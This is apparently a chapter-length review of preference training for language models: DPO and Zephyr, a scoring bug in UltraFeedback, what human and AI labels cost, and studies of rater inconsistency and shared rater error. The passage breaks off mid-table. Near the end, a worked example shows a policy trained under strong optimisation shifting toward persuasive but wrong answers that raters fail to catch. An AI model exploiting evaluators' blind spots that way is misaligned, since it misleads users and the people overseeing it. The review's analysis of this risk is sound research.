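At Hugging Face, Tunstall, Beeching and colleagues (2023) used the UltraFeedback dataset in *Zephyr* to train a small chat model without any human labels. They started with Mistral 7B, an open model with seven billion parameters, and first trained it to imitate about 200,000 conversations written by GPT-3.5. Then, for each UltraFeedback prompt, they paired the highest-scoring answer with one of the other three, chosen at random, and trained the model to prefer the highest-scoring one.

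They did this with direct preference optimisation (DPO), a method from earlier that year that needs no separate reward model. It starts from the optimal policy for a given reward, which is proportional to π₀(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β). Solving for the reward gives

r(x, y) = β · log(π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)) + c(x),

where c(x) depends only on the prompt and so cancels in the Bradley-Terry formula. Putting this expression into the reward model's loss gives

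loss = −log σ(β · log(π(y⁺|x) / π₀(y⁺|x)) − β · log(π(y⁻|x) / π₀(y⁻|x))).

Training on this loss raises the probability of the chosen answer relative to the rejected one, compared with the starting model. The policy does not generate answers during training, and a run took two to four hours on 16 GPUs. The drawback is that all the labels are for answers that other models wrote before training began, although Anthropic's experiment had shown the value of labeling the policy's own recent answers.

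Zephyr scored 7.34 out of 10 on MT-Bench, a test of conversation skills. Meta's Llama 2 chat model, which had ten times as many parameters and was trained on human labels, scored 6.86, but it was slightly ahead on a second test. GPT-4 graded the answers on both tests, and Tunstall and colleagues warn that it favours long answers and models trained on its output. They did not examine safety, and Zephyr remained weak at mathematics and coding.

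Zephyr also had the mismatch that Sharma and colleagues criticise, with GPT-3.5 as the teacher and GPT-4 as the judge. Tunstall and colleagues tried replacing the preference stage with imitation of the highest-scoring UltraFeedback answers, and the MT-Bench score fell from 6.64 to 6.19. One round of preference training instead raised it from 6.64 to 7.00. This is compatible with Sharma and colleagues' criticism, because the best of four answers from a mixed pool of models is often worse than an answer from GPT-4.

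### The scoring bug in UltraFeedback

In November 2023, staff at Argilla, a company that makes data-labelling software, sorted UltraFeedback by score and read the answers at the top. Many were poor, and GPT-4's critiques of them were highly negative. The GitHub user dvsrepo (2023), in *Curate UltraFeedack dataset's overall_score*, attributed this to a bug in the overall score. Answers that GPT-4 had given the lowest score, 1 or less, appeared in the dataset with high scores such as 10.

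The bug did much more damage per label than a rater's mistake on a close pair, because it scored the worst answers to a prompt as the best. The errors affected the clearest cases and always favored bad answers. Any developer who picked the answer with the highest overall score would train a model to prefer the answers GPT-4 had rejected most strongly. Asking GPT-4 again would not have helped, since its judgments were sound and the mistake came afterwards.

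The four separate scores came from a different step. Tunstall and colleagues write that they chose the answer with the highest mean score, which suggests that they averaged those four. But Argilla found the same mismatch in Zephyr's training data, so they apparently used the overall score instead. Zephyr therefore performed well despite some reversed labels. Argilla trained its own model, Notus, on a corrected selection and reported an improvement.

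The bug may also have affected a result in the original paper. Cui and colleagues found that a reward model trained on the overall scores predicted 62.0% of the WebGPT labels correctly, compared with 65.2% for one trained on the four separate scores. They suggested that separate criteria are more precise, or that seeing four answers together makes scoring more consistent. If the overall scores in that test contained the bug, it could also explain the difference.

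Converting ratings into preferences is risky even without a bug, because the resulting labels may differ from those given by direct comparison. *Peering Through Preferences* (2023), a study of feedback methods, found that annotators' ratings of two answers conflicted with their direct ranking of the same answers in 60% of comparisons, for both people and AI judges.

*Distributionally Robust Listwise Preference Optimization* (2026) trained much newer models on UltraFeedback, and its evaluation prompt still specifies an overall score from 1 to 10.

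### Tasks that evaluators could check

The human evaluators in these experiments all judged answers they could read and assess quickly. The summaries in Lee and colleagues' test were about as long as a text message, and AlpacaFarm used simple instructions with a single reply. If evaluators like two policies equally on such tasks, the policies are probably about equally good. Equal ratings would be much weaker evidence of equal quality for long computer programs or mathematical proofs, where an evaluator may miss an error that makes one answer worthless.

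Cui and colleagues encountered an early version of this problem on questions about coding, mathematics and logic, where GPT-4 and the students disagreed about how often the team's policy lost. An expert worked out the correct answers, and the results closely matched the students' judgments, showing that GPT-4 had underrated the policy. Model judges have since become far better at mathematics, so how they compare with people may have changed, but none of these experiments can show in which direction.

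The judges were also usually much more capable than the policies they trained. Dubois and colleagues point out that a developer building the most advanced model has no stronger model to use as a judge. Lee and colleagues' experiments with a judge no larger than the policy come closest to that situation, but they covered only short summaries and helpful replies.

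## What one judgment costs, from 2017 to 2026

The raters in Lee and colleagues' experiments judged short texts, which takes little time. As models' tasks got harder, each comparison took longer and required more expensive raters. Over the same period, AI judges made ordinary comparisons far cheaper.

### From four seconds to ten minutes

In 2017, Christiano and colleagues estimated that 5,000 labels for an Atari game took about five hours of work, or 3.6 seconds each. At the US minimum wage this came to about $36, less than a cent per label. The computing for the same run, a day on a rented machine with one graphics processor, cost about $25. The researchers concluded that reducing the number of labels further would gain little, since halving it would save only $18 of the $61 total.

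A comparison for WebGPT in 2021 took about ten minutes, roughly 170 times as long. In the full procedure, contractors read two answers with their sources, rated the sources' trustworthiness, marked how well the sources supported each claim, scored the answers on several criteria, and then gave an overall verdict. For most of the project, contractors had to complete the intermediate steps in only a tenth of comparisons. Nakano and colleagues used only the verdict for training, and they merged "much better" with "better". They also tried training the reward model to predict some of the other ratings, but this did not significantly improve its accuracy.

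At ten minutes each, the project's 21,500 comparisons amount to about 3,600 hours of work, nearly two years for one full-time employee. Doubling the number of comparisons raised the reward model's accuracy by about 1.8 percentage points. Doubling the 16,000 comparisons used for training to get another such gain would have taken about 2,700 more hours.

### What raters can charge

Hourly rates have also risen well above the minimum wage. AITraining.jobs' *AI Training Jobs & Remote AI Trainer Jobs* (2026), a job board's summary of 3,262 advertised rates, gives a median of $50 an hour in early December 2026 and a typical range of $35 to $150. These jobs include writing, coding and other work besides comparing answers.

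Specialists can earn much more. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026) reports that recruiters were offering civil rights attorneys $400 an hour in October. But pay varies within a profession. AITraining.jobs' *The AI Training Rate Card* lists median rates that different platforms advertise to US residents for work in law, medicine and finance, ranging from $24 to $300 an hour.

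The table below combines these rates with the time each task takes. The two rows for 2026 comparisons are illustrative and assume that a comparison still takes ten minutes.

| Task | Time | Hourly rate | Labour cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparing two Atari clips, 2017 | 3.6 seconds | $7.25 | $0.007 |
| Comparing two WebGPT answers, at the minimum wage | 10 minutes | $7.25 | $1.21 |
| The same comparison at the median advertised rate, 2026 | 10 minutes | $50 | $8.33 |
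| The same comparison by a $400-an-hour lawyer, 2026 | 10 minutes | $400 | $67 |

Most of the increase comes from the extra time each judgment takes. Judging researched answers instead of clips multiplies the cost by about 170, and paying the median advertised rate instead of the minimum wage multiplies it by another seven.

Some expert tasks take much longer than ten minutes. 凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026), a Chinese news feature whose title means "Their new job is teaching AI to replace them", follows a writer who joined a project run by Mercor, a company that sells training data to AI developers. She first saw the work advertised at $45 an hour and up. Several hundred people on the project were writing sample questions, ideal answers and detailed criteria for judging answers, and each task took several hours. At $45 an hour, a three-hour task costs $135 before review.

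Advertised rates only roughly indicate what developers pay and what workers earn, because they leave out the platform's charges and workers' unpaid hours. *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a report on US data workers by the union AWU-CWA and the campaign group TechEquity, includes complaints about low wages, waiting for work and unpaid training. The writer in the Chinese feature lost her first project within days, when Mercor paused and then cancelled it.

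### The price of an AI label

The estimate by Lee and colleagues that AI labels were more than ten times cheaper rests on 2023 list prices. Language models charge by the token, a word or part of a word. OpenAI charged $0.03 per thousand tokens that GPT-4 read and $0.06 per thousand that it wrote. Labelling a pair of summaries required an average of 830 tokens of input and 61 tokens of written reasoning, and the judge saw each pair twice, once in each order:

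2 × (830 × $0.03/1,000 + 61 × $0.06/1,000) = $0.057.

For the human price, they used Google Cloud's annotation service, which charged an average of about $0.11 per 50 words. A post and two summaries came to 304 words:

304 × $0.11/50 = $0.67.

At these prices, labelling all 92,000 or so comparisons in the summary dataset would cost about $62,000 with people and $5,300 with GPT-4. Relabelling every pair under new instructions would cost the same amount again.

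Both figures are approximate. The experiments used Google's PaLM 2 as the judge, so GPT-4's price is a stand-in for PaLM 2's. The human price depends only on the number of words, although two short answers can take a long time to check. At the 2026 median rate of $50 an hour, $0.67 pays for 48 seconds of a person's time.

The price of an AI label also depends heavily on how much the judge writes. In the 2023 estimate, input tokens accounted for 87% of the cost because the reasoning was only a few sentences long. Newer models can write thousands of tokens of reasoning before they answer. The next table keeps the 830 tokens of input and the two passes but varies the length of the reasoning, first at GPT-4's 2023 prices and then for a hypothetical model at a tenth of those prices.

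| Reasoning per pass | At GPT-4's 2023 prices | At a tenth of those prices |
|---|---|---|
| 61 tokens | $0.057 | $0.006 |
| 1,000 tokens | $0.17 | $0.017 |
| 5,000 tokens | $0.65 | $0.065 |
| 20,000 tokens | $2.45 | $0.24 |

Writing about 5,000 tokens per pass instead of 61 would therefore offset a tenfold price cut. At the 2023 prices, an AI label would cost as much as the human label if the judge wrote about 5,200 tokens per pass. At a tenth of those prices, the judge would have to write about 55,000 tokens per pass for the costs to match.

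Repeated judgments also add to the cost. Lee and colleagues tried averaging 16 chains of reasoning, which takes 32 passes per pair, and found that it lowered the judge's agreement with people. At GPT-4's prices, those passes would have cost about $0.91, more than the human label.

### What the price per label leaves out

Lee and colleagues acknowledge that their estimate omits the cost of training raters, the higher price of experts and the work of setting up an AI judge. Quality control also adds to the cost of human judgments. Every WebGPT contractor completed the same 100 or so comparisons, which at ten minutes each took about 17 hours per person, on top of the paid trial and the researchers' own time.

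An AI judge needs someone to write its instructions, test different versions and check its choices against people's. Most of this cost is the same for a thousand labels as for a million. If F is the fixed cost, c the price of each label and N the number of labels, the average cost of a label is

c + F/N.

If setting up the AI judge costs $10,000 more than recruiting and training raters, and each label costs $0.057 from the judge and $0.67 from a person, the judge becomes cheaper overall after about 16,000 comparisons, so people may cost less for a small project.

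Checking the judge can be the largest fixed cost in specialist fields, because it requires the human labels that the judge is supposed to replace. If a judge agrees with people 78% of the time, measuring that rate to within about 4 percentage points takes 400 human comparisons. These would cost $268 at Google's 2023 rate. If each comparison took ten minutes, they would cost about $3,300 at $50 an hour, or about $27,000 at a lawyer's rate of $400 an hour.

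*Metric Match* (Unell, Boneh and colleagues, 2026) aims to reduce this cost by choosing more carefully which examples people label. The paper cites rates of up to $500 an hour for oncologists, on tasks that can take several hours. Its method has other language models score every example, which is cheap, and measures how closely the judge agrees with those models overall. It then draws 20 random subsets and sends people the one in which the judge's agreement with the other models is closest to that overall figure. Across 15 datasets, compared with choosing examples at random, this reduced the average error in estimating the judge's reliability by 18.7% and the number of human labels required by 32.5%. In a medical example it saved up to $1,041.67. The method relies on the judge's agreement with other models varying across subsets in much the same way as its agreement with people.

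### Why speed can matter more than price

Labels become less useful as the policy changes, so a developer who renews them roughly every week, as Anthropic and Meta did, needs each batch within that week. Collecting 5,000 ten-minute comparisons in a week takes 21 people working full-time. An AI judge can compare many pairs at once, so the time it takes depends mainly on how much computing power the developer has.

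In 2017, Christiano and colleagues wanted many labels early in training and fewer later, halving the rate each time the number of training steps doubled. Contractors worked at uneven speeds, so the researchers could follow this plan only approximately. They attribute one simulated robot's irregular progress to a contractor who departed from the usual schedule. For two other robots, one of the researchers did the labelling because time was short.

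Reinforcement learning also needs a score for everything the policy produces. Christiano and colleagues estimate that their reward model reduced the amount of human feedback needed by a factor of roughly 1,000. Without it, labelling for an Atari game would have taken about 5,000 hours instead of five. At the minimum wage, that labelling would have cost $36,000, compared with $25 for the run's computing. Finishing it within the day that training took would have required more than 200 raters working around the clock.

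If an AI judge scores every answer directly, as in Lee and colleagues' version without a reward model, the developer pays for the judge throughout training. At GPT-4's 2023 prices, one scoring call of the length Lee and colleagues estimated cost nearly $0.03, so scoring a million answers would have cost almost $29,000. The researchers used the smallest version of PaLM 2 as the judge in these experiments to keep computing costs down.

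### What laboratories spend on human data

AI laboratories still pay people for data, even though AI labels are cheaper. Estimates of the total are rough. *Feeding the machine*, a feature on the data industry, warns that there are "no good statistics", but it cites investors and industry insiders who put the laboratories' spending on data at more than $10 billion a year, most of it from about five companies.

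A lower figure, about $1 billion a year for each leading laboratory, is also widely quoted. Lu (2025), in a recruitment company's guide, *How AI Labs Are Hiring People to Train Models*, takes it from a 2025 investigation by *Time* magazine. *Data Annotator Recruiting for AI Labs*, another recruiter's guide, credits it to *Time* by way of micro1, a company that supplies such data. The two guides are therefore not independent evidence, and micro1 has an interest in making its market look large.

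Figures from individual suppliers suggest that an industry total of several billion dollars is plausible. Mercor pays 30,000 contractors more than $4 million a day, according to The Star's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026). That is nearly $1.5 billion a year, or about $930 a week per contractor, equal to 19 hours of work at the median advertised rate. Hornstein and Weinberg report in *Handshake, Mercor Revenue Surges on Demand for Human Contractors to Train AI* that annualized gross revenue from AI training at Handshake, a former job site for graduates, had risen from $550 million to nearly $1 billion. Both companies supply lawyers, doctors and other specialists.

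These sums are still small compared with spending on computing. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to Josh You's *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, from the research group Epoch AI. If the company spends between $1 billion and $2 billion a year on human data, that is 3% to 5% of its computing spending at the current rate. In the 2017 Atari experiments, labels cost almost one and a half times as much as computing, though the comparison is loose because Anthropic's computing spending covers much more than training on preferences.

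Total spending on people can rise even as the price of an ordinary label falls sharply, because developers may spend more than they save on other kinds of human work. Suppose a developer pays people $670,000 for a million ordinary comparisons, at $0.67 per comparison. It then switches those comparisons to an AI judge at $0.057 each, for $57,000, and hires lawyers for 20,000 other comparisons at $67 each, for $1.34 million. The developer now buys 98% fewer human judgments but spends twice as much on them.

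The supplier figures fit this pattern but do not prove it, because they combine comparisons with example answers, written criteria and other data. Spending on human preference labels could have fallen while the total rose. *Feeding the machine* attributes most of the recent improvements in models to training on smaller, custom datasets that AI companies pay experts premium prices to make.

Written criteria can also justify a high price because a developer can reuse them. If an AI judge uses the criteria from a $135 task to score 10,000 answers, the expert's work costs 1.35 cents per answer, about twice the price of a label in 2017.

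## Studies of human labels since 2023: disagreement and instability

In the paid labelling projects of 2020 to 2023, two raters typically agreed on a little over 70% of comparisons. The Bradley-Terry model treats their disagreements as random error around one true value for each answer. Since 2023, researchers have looked more closely at what raters disagree about and whether the same rater makes the same choice twice.

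Raters can disagree for at least three reasons. Some are careless. Others read both answers properly but have different tastes or values. Still others have no view until they are asked, then form one from whatever stands out, such as the wording of the instructions.

Collecting more labels averages out careless errors. If raters' tastes differ, more labels only give a more precise estimate of how the raters split, and the developer still has to decide whose preferences to follow. If raters form their preferences on the spot, more labels collected under the same instructions converge on the preferences those instructions produce, and different instructions might reverse the result.

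Asking the same people twice helps separate these causes. If 70% of people firmly prefer answer A and 30% firmly prefer B, two people agree 58% of the time (0.7² + 0.3²), but each person always repeats their own choice. If instead everyone picks A 70% of the time, two people still agree 58% of the time, but each person also repeats their own choice only 58% of the time.

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) includes a small test of this kind. Participants compared answers to questions from their own ChatGPT histories, and ten of them judged 75 pairs again three days later without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer 68% of the time, with a margin of error of about 11 points. A switch to "about the same" counted as a change. Agreement was 74% where they had first called an answer much better and 59% where they had called it slightly better, though with so few pairs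 that difference could be chance. These people agreed with themselves about as often as two different people had agreed in the earlier projects. The tasks differ, but this suggests that stable differences in taste cannot explain all the disagreement.

### Careless labels and close calls

Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Modeling Requires Automatic Adjustment Based on Data Quality*, looked for bad labels in Anthropic's public dataset of helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons. They trained ten reward models on the same labels in different orders, then averaged the models' score gap between the chosen and rejected answers in each pair. In about a quarter of the pairs, the rejected answer scored higher on average, even though the models had trained on those labels. In one such pair, someone asked how to study efficiently for a test, and the rater chose "That's a tough one" over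 a paragraph of advice.

The researchers then had GPT-4 relabel held-out pairs. It agreed with the original label 96% of the time where the models' scores most strongly supported that label, 54% where the gap was near zero, and 16% where the scores most strongly contradicted it. A reward model trained only on the 20% of labels with the lowest gaps did worse than chance on held-out data.

Some of these labels are surely mistakes, but the method cannot show how many. Ten models trained on the same labels all learn what most raters preferred, so a label that reflects a rater's unusual taste looks the same as a mistake. GPT-4's judgments may also reflect the majority's taste.

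Many other disagreements are about whether either answer is better. In *Diffusion Large Language Models as Judges* (2026), six people compared 120 pairs of answers and could call a tie. The researchers excluded the person who agreed least with the others. Among the remaining five, 63% of disagreements were between a tie and a clear choice, and in the other 37% raters picked opposite answers. A form without a tie option forces raters who see no difference to pick an answer anyway, and the dataset then records their arbitrary choice as a preference.

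### What raters disagree about

*Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) studied two datasets with several labels per pair of answers. MultiPref has about 10,000 pairs, each judged by four raters. HelpSteer2 has about 12,000 pairs, for which three to five raters scored each answer from 1 to 5. The researchers restored the high-disagreement pairs that the original release of HelpSteer2 had left out.

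The researchers called a pair of answers diverging if raters preferred different answers and at least one rater felt strongly. By this definition, 39% of pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2 diverged. The researchers drew up ten categories of causes from 100 diverging pairs in each dataset. Three of the researchers then sorted 50 new diverging pairs from each dataset into these categories, and a pair could fall into more than one.

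| What the raters disagreed about | Example | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length and detail | 356 words or 53 on whether to give a gold or a silver necklace | 38% | 44% |
| Format | Different headings and lists in a comparison of two hot pots | 20% | 32% |
| Unclear request | Whether "pretend you are a server" calls for a description or a command prompt | 20% | 22% |
| Taste in writing | Two bean recipes in the style of "Jabberwocky" | 14% | 22% |
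| Technical depth | Two explanations of Schrödinger's cat | 10% | 10% |
| Errors in an answer | A wrong method for a problem in number theory | 14% | 24% |
| Two kinds of refusal | Two ways of rejecting a prejudiced question | 20% | 0% |
| Safety | Whether to describe ways of physically disciplining a pet | 16% | 0% |
| Complying or refusing | A video game about overthrowing the US government | 5% | 4% |
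| Claimed inability | A sum written in garbled characters | 4% | 4% |

Earlier work had found that raters favour long answers on average, but these results show that individual raters often want different lengths.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreement comes from individual preferences, not rater error. Their percentages are weaker evidence for this than they appear, because the categories describe the answers and none covers a rater who misread or clicked at random. The "Errors" category refers to errors made by the model. Almost any two answers differ in length or format, so a careless label would usually fall into one of those categories. Requiring at least one strong preference does remove many arbitrary choices, but the researchers inferred the causes of disagreement from the text, without asking raters for their reasons or having them judge the pairs again.

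### What a reward model does with a split vote

Developers commonly reduce several labels to the majority's choice, so training treats a three-to-two vote the same as a unanimous one. Zhang and colleagues trained a model on HelpSteer2's combined scores and measured how far apart it scored the two answers in new pairs. The gap was 1.57 points when raters agreed on a winner and 0.86 when most called a tie. When some raters strongly preferred one answer and others strongly preferred the other, the gap was 1.34, closer to the gap for agreement than to the gap for ties.

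Training on every individual label made the gaps between answers' scores smaller but did not single out the divisive pairs. It ought to have helped, since the Bradley-Terry model fits an even split with a gap of zero. The researchers used small gaps to predict which pairs had strongly divided the raters, then measured how often a divided pair ranked as more divisive than an agreed one, where 0.5 is chance. Models that give each answer a single score got between 0.44 and 0.49, whichever labels they had trained on.

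A single score for each answer also cannot show whether raters are indifferent or disagree. Zhang and colleagues therefore trained a model that gives each answer's score a mean and a spread. The difference between two answers' scores then follows a bell curve. The area within half a point of zero is the predicted share of ties, and the area beyond 1.5 points in either direction is the predicted share of strong preferences. If the difference has a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 0.3, the model predicts that 90% of raters will call a tie. If the mean is still zero but the standard deviation is 2, it predicts 20% ties and 45% strong preferences, split evenly between the two answers.

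This model predicted preferences as accurately as the standard ones and scored 0.62 and 0.58 at finding divisive pairs in the two datasets. Another version, which predicts the distribution of ratings from 1 to 5, scored 0.65 on HelpSteer2. That is good enough for suggesting pairs for a person to check, but not for sorting a dataset automatically.

### Swapping the chosen answer

Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, tested whether raters notice when someone else changes their choice. The method comes from psychology, where experimenters had people choose between photographs of faces, secretly swapped the photographs and asked for reasons. Most people did not notice and explained a choice they had never made, an effect called *choice blindness*.

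Wu recruited 50 people online and gave each 20 pairs from Anthropic's dataset. Participants read a conversation and two replies side by side and picked the better reply. On half the trials, they then saw a single reply on a new page, under a heading that said they had selected it, and had to explain why. On four of these trials, each participant saw the reply they had rejected. The reply had no A or B label, and participants could not look back at the pair.

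Participants explicitly objected in 18 of the 200 swapped trials, so 91% of swaps went undetected. Of the 50 participants, 39 never objected. One participant had chosen an explanation of why Lucifer is called the morning star. The page instead showed the other reply, which wrongly described Lucifer as a planet, and the participant praised it as specific and accurate.

Someone can pick a reply for a good reason and then forget which of two unfamiliar texts it was, so a missed swap does not prove that the first choice was random. In 34.5% of the swapped trials, the explanation matched the reply the participant had originally chosen, so participants still remembered some of their reasons. In 21%, it matched the swapped reply, which is the clearest evidence that participants made up reasons afterwards. In another 35.5%, the explanation was too vague to trace to either reply. Nine people who had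 never objected during the task described the swap in a questionnaire afterwards, so some participants noticed it and carried on.

The swap also came after the choice, when the platform in an ordinary labelling job would already have saved the original label. The experiment therefore shows that raters are poor at checking a record of their own choices, and that their written explanations are weak evidence of why they chose. Wu leaves the question of whether they would choose differently on another day to future work. Language models sorted the explanations, though Wu reports manual checks of where the explanations' content came from.

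More worrying for the labels themselves, participants' original choices matched the dataset's existing labels only 56.1% of the time, compared with the 63% that Anthropic had reported between its workers and researchers. If both sets of labels contain independent errors at the same rate, 56.1% agreement means each label is right about 67% of the time. Part of the reason may be that the replies were short and could share most of their wording. (The same paper's test of fifteen AI judges belongs with the other evidence on automated judges.)

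### Flipping labels on purpose

Wu also measured how much wrong labels harm reward models by randomly flipping labels in Anthropic's 160,800 training pairs. Wu trained two models, one with 86 million parameters and one with 2 billion, and tested them on pairs with unflipped labels. The tests measured *pairwise accuracy*, the share of pairs in which the chosen answer scores higher, and *reward margin*, how much higher the chosen answer scores on average.

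Flipping 16.3% of the labels halved the smaller model's margin, and flipping 32.6% halved the larger model's. Accuracy changed little at low flip rates. The smaller model lost 0.9 percentage points with 10% of labels flipped, 2.5 points with 20% and 4.5 points with 30%.

The Bradley-Terry formula predicts much of this. Under the formula, flipping 16.3% of labels cuts a score gap of 2.20 points to 1.21 but leaves the better answer ahead, so accuracy does not change. The larger model kept wider gaps than the formula predicts. Shen, Sharma and Qin (2024), in *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*, had found the same pattern on four datasets. With 30% of labels flipped, their reward models kept between 79% and 95% of their original accuracy, while the predicted probabilities moved towards 50%.

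Lowering β can make up for smaller margins, but the flips also changed which answers scored higher. With 10% of labels flipped, Wu's smaller model ranked 11.3% of test pairs differently from the version trained on unflipped labels. About 6.1% of pairs went from right to wrong and 5.2% from wrong to right, so accuracy fell by only 0.9 points. Flipping 30% of labels also raised the correlation between score and length from 0.16 to 0.29.

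To test how flipped labels affect a model's answers, Wu generated 64 answers to each of 200 prompts and kept the one that a corrupted reward model scored highest. Wu then rescored the chosen answers with a reward model trained on unflipped labels. The more labels Wu had flipped, the less the chosen answers improved on a random pick. At 50% the improvement disappeared, as expected, because labels flipped half the time contain no information about which answer is better. Even then, the corrupted model's own scores kept rising as it chose from more answers, so a developer who watched only those scores would think the answers were steadily improving.

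When Wu reversed the labels on the 30% of pairs with the largest margins, the reward signal stayed largely intact, but reversing the 30% with the smallest margins nearly destroyed it. After the small-margin reversal, the smaller model ranked 40% of test pairs differently from its clean version, compared with 23% after the large-margin reversal.

A likely reason is that clear pairs are largely redundant. Thousands of them show that a relevant answer beats an irrelevant one, so the remaining labels can outweigh the flipped ones. Finer distinctions appear mainly in close pairs, and reversing all of those leaves little to correct the model. Close pairs also have more influence on training. A label's weight in updating the scores is 1 − σ(d), where d is the labelled winner's lead. This weight is only 0.05 for a correctly labelled pair with a lead of 3 points, compared with 0.5 for an even pair.

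This explanation is incomplete, because the same formula gives a flipped clear pair a pull of 0.95. Each wrong label on a clear pair should therefore pull harder than one on a close pair, as those caused by the bug in UltraFeedback's scores would have done. Wang and colleagues also found that reversing the labels with the lowest gaps in the same Anthropic dataset improved training, apparently because many had been wrong.

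Wu's test also exaggerates the harm hesitant raters would do, because Wu reversed every label in the group, which trains the model toward the opposite preference. A rater who guesses at random on close pairs gets about half of them wrong, so those labels carry no information. They would do as much damage as reversed labels only if something biased most raters toward the wrong answer.

### Whether a label records a preference

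Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position*, earlier titled *Measuring Human Preferences in RLHF is a Social Science Problem*, that developers should find out whether labels record preferences before debating how to combine them. They draw on decades of survey research. In 1964, the political scientist Philip Converse reported that many people who answered the same political question months apart gave nearly unrelated answers, as if they had no opinion and were just being cooperative.

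Ghafouri and colleagues sort raters' responses into four types, each with its own remedy:

- A *non-attitude* is an answer from someone with no preference. Developers should discard it or give it less weight.
- A *constructed preference* forms on the spot from whatever considerations come to mind. It contains some information, but may not hold under another wording.
- A *measurement artifact* comes from a confusing form or a rater who misunderstood the task, so the developer should fix the form or screen the raters.
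- A *genuine preference* stays fairly stable over time and across wordings. Only here does it make sense to ask whose preferences should count.

The researchers acknowledge that consistency checks don't show whether raters interpret a criterion the same way. If one rater always takes "helpful" to mean informative and another always takes it to mean comforting, both would pass every repeat test.

The researchers looked at PRISM, a dataset in which people scored chatbot replies on a 100-point scale, and found 44 cases where someone had scored the same reply to the same prompt at least 15 points apart. One person gave "Hi there! How can I help you today?" scores of 10, 50 and 100. The researchers classed 25 of the cases as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, four as artifacts and one as a genuine but unsettled view. These counts cover only the inconsistent cases and rest on the researchers'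 judgment. They generally called a case a non-attitude when they could think of no preference that would explain the scores, but careless clicking would explain them equally well. They reply that inconsistency persists among raters who pass attention checks and varies with the type of content.

A second dataset, PluriHarms, gives better evidence that wording affects ratings. Its raters scored how harmful requests were. For three pairs of requests that the researchers judged equivalent, a rater's two scores differed by more than 30 points in 16.7% of cases. One rater gave 100 to a request for steps to override a reactor's boron controls while ignoring alarms, and 0 to a differently phrased request for much the same thing.

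The more consistent half of the raters also gave harm scores 13 points higher on average, and leaving out the least consistent raters changed the majority's view of whether a request was harmful in 18.6% of cases. The scale may explain part of this, because a rater who scores nearly everything close to 100 cannot differ much between similar requests and so looks consistent. Both datasets also use numerical scores, which Christiano and colleagues had found people give less consistently than comparisons. The results may therefore overstate the problem for ordinary preference labels.

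### Weighting raters by reliability

Ghafouri and colleagues consider the objection that a better statistical model could absorb these inconsistencies. Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*, offer such a model, which they call Reliability-Guided Preference Optimization (RGPO). It assumes that each pair has a true label, which is A, B or a tie, and that each rater has a fixed probability of giving each label when a particular one is true. The probability that t is the true label, given the votes, is proportional to

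b(t) · C₁(t, v₁) · C₂(t, v₂) · …,

where b(t) is how common label t is overall, v₁ is the first rater's vote, and C₁(t, v₁) is the probability of that vote from that rater if t is true. Neither the true labels nor the raters' habits are known at the start. The method estimates the labels from the habits, then the habits from the labels, and repeats until the figures settle.

A reliable rater's label can outweigh those of a less reliable majority. Suppose there are no ties, two raters who are each right 60% of the time choose A, and one who is right 90% of the time chooses B. The odds in favour of A are (0.6/0.4)² × (0.1/0.9) = 0.25, so B is the better answer with 80% probability.

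RGPO drops pairs whose most likely label is a tie. On MultiPref, it labels 29% of pairs as ties, compared with 12% under an ordinary vote. It gives the remaining pairs more weight in training when reliable raters agree. With its scaling constant set to 1, a pair gets a weight of 0.51 if five equally reliable raters split three to two, and 0.88 if they are unanimous.

Huang and colleagues added RGPO to DPO and two related methods, using two small open models and the MultiPref and HelpSteer2 datasets. RGPO raised 32 of 36 benchmark results, and 15 of the gains were statistically significant. For Llama 3 8B trained with DPO on MultiPref, it raised the length-adjusted win rate against a GPT-4 model from 35.6% to 38.3%. Most of that gain came from re-estimating the labels, since removing the pairs that raters were least confident about raised the rate only to 36.1%.

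One of the largest gains was on HelpSteer2, where RGPO raised Llama 3's win rate on a test of difficult requests from 6.1% with one of the methods to 26.1%. This was still below the 36.9% the model had scored before any of this training. AI judges decided the benchmark results, so the gains do not show that people liked the answers more. HelpSteer2 does not identify its raters, so the researchers used each label's position in the list as a stand-in for the rater's identity.

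RGPO is best suited to correcting for careless raters, because it treats every departure from the estimated true label as unreliability. A rater who consistently prefers short answers would get a low reliability score in a group that prefers long ones. If the instructions push most raters towards the same answer, RGPO will treat it as the true label and give lower scores to raters who chose differently. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating a small subset of questions, some of them reworded, which would expose both problems and cost far less than labelling everything twice.

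## Studies of human labels since 2023: errors that raters share

If nearly every rater makes the same error every time, researchers can't detect it by repeating questions or comparing raters. The preference for copied sentences among OpenAI's raters in 2019 may have been such an error. Since 2023, researchers have looked for others by giving raters answers whose truth could be checked independently.

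Unlike noise, a shared error does not cancel as labels accumulate, and the policy learns to write answers that benefit from it. Suppose half of a policy's answers are correct, 40% are plainly wrong and 10% are wrong but persuasive. The reward model scores plainly wrong answers 2 points below correct ones, but the raters fell for the persuasive ones, so it scores those 1 point above. The formula for the optimal policy then gives these shares:

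| | Correct | Plainly wrong | Persuasive but wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 50.0% | 40.0% | 10.0% |
| Mild training (β = 1) | 60.5% | 6.6% | 32.9% |
| Stronger training (β = 0.5) | 40.1% | 0.6% | 59.3% |

Mild training helps because it removes obviously wrong answers. Stronger training leaves the policy less accurate than it was at the start, although its average score keeps rising. Persuasive answers make up a fifth of the wrong ones before training and 99% afterwards, so raters go from catching most errors to missing nearly all of them.

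### Confident answers hide factual errors

Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, tested whether a confident tone hides mistakes. They had five language models write news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides, and used hidden instructions to vary the tone. Raters from Prolific, a recruitment platform, then marked whether each answer contained any of seven kinds of error. All were native English speakers with perfect approval records. The researchers also checked a sample of 300 answers themselves, about 60 for each version of the instructions.

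| Instruction to the model | Factual errors: raters | Factual errors: researchers | Misstates the request: raters | Misstates the request: researchers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% | 5.0% | 15.2% |
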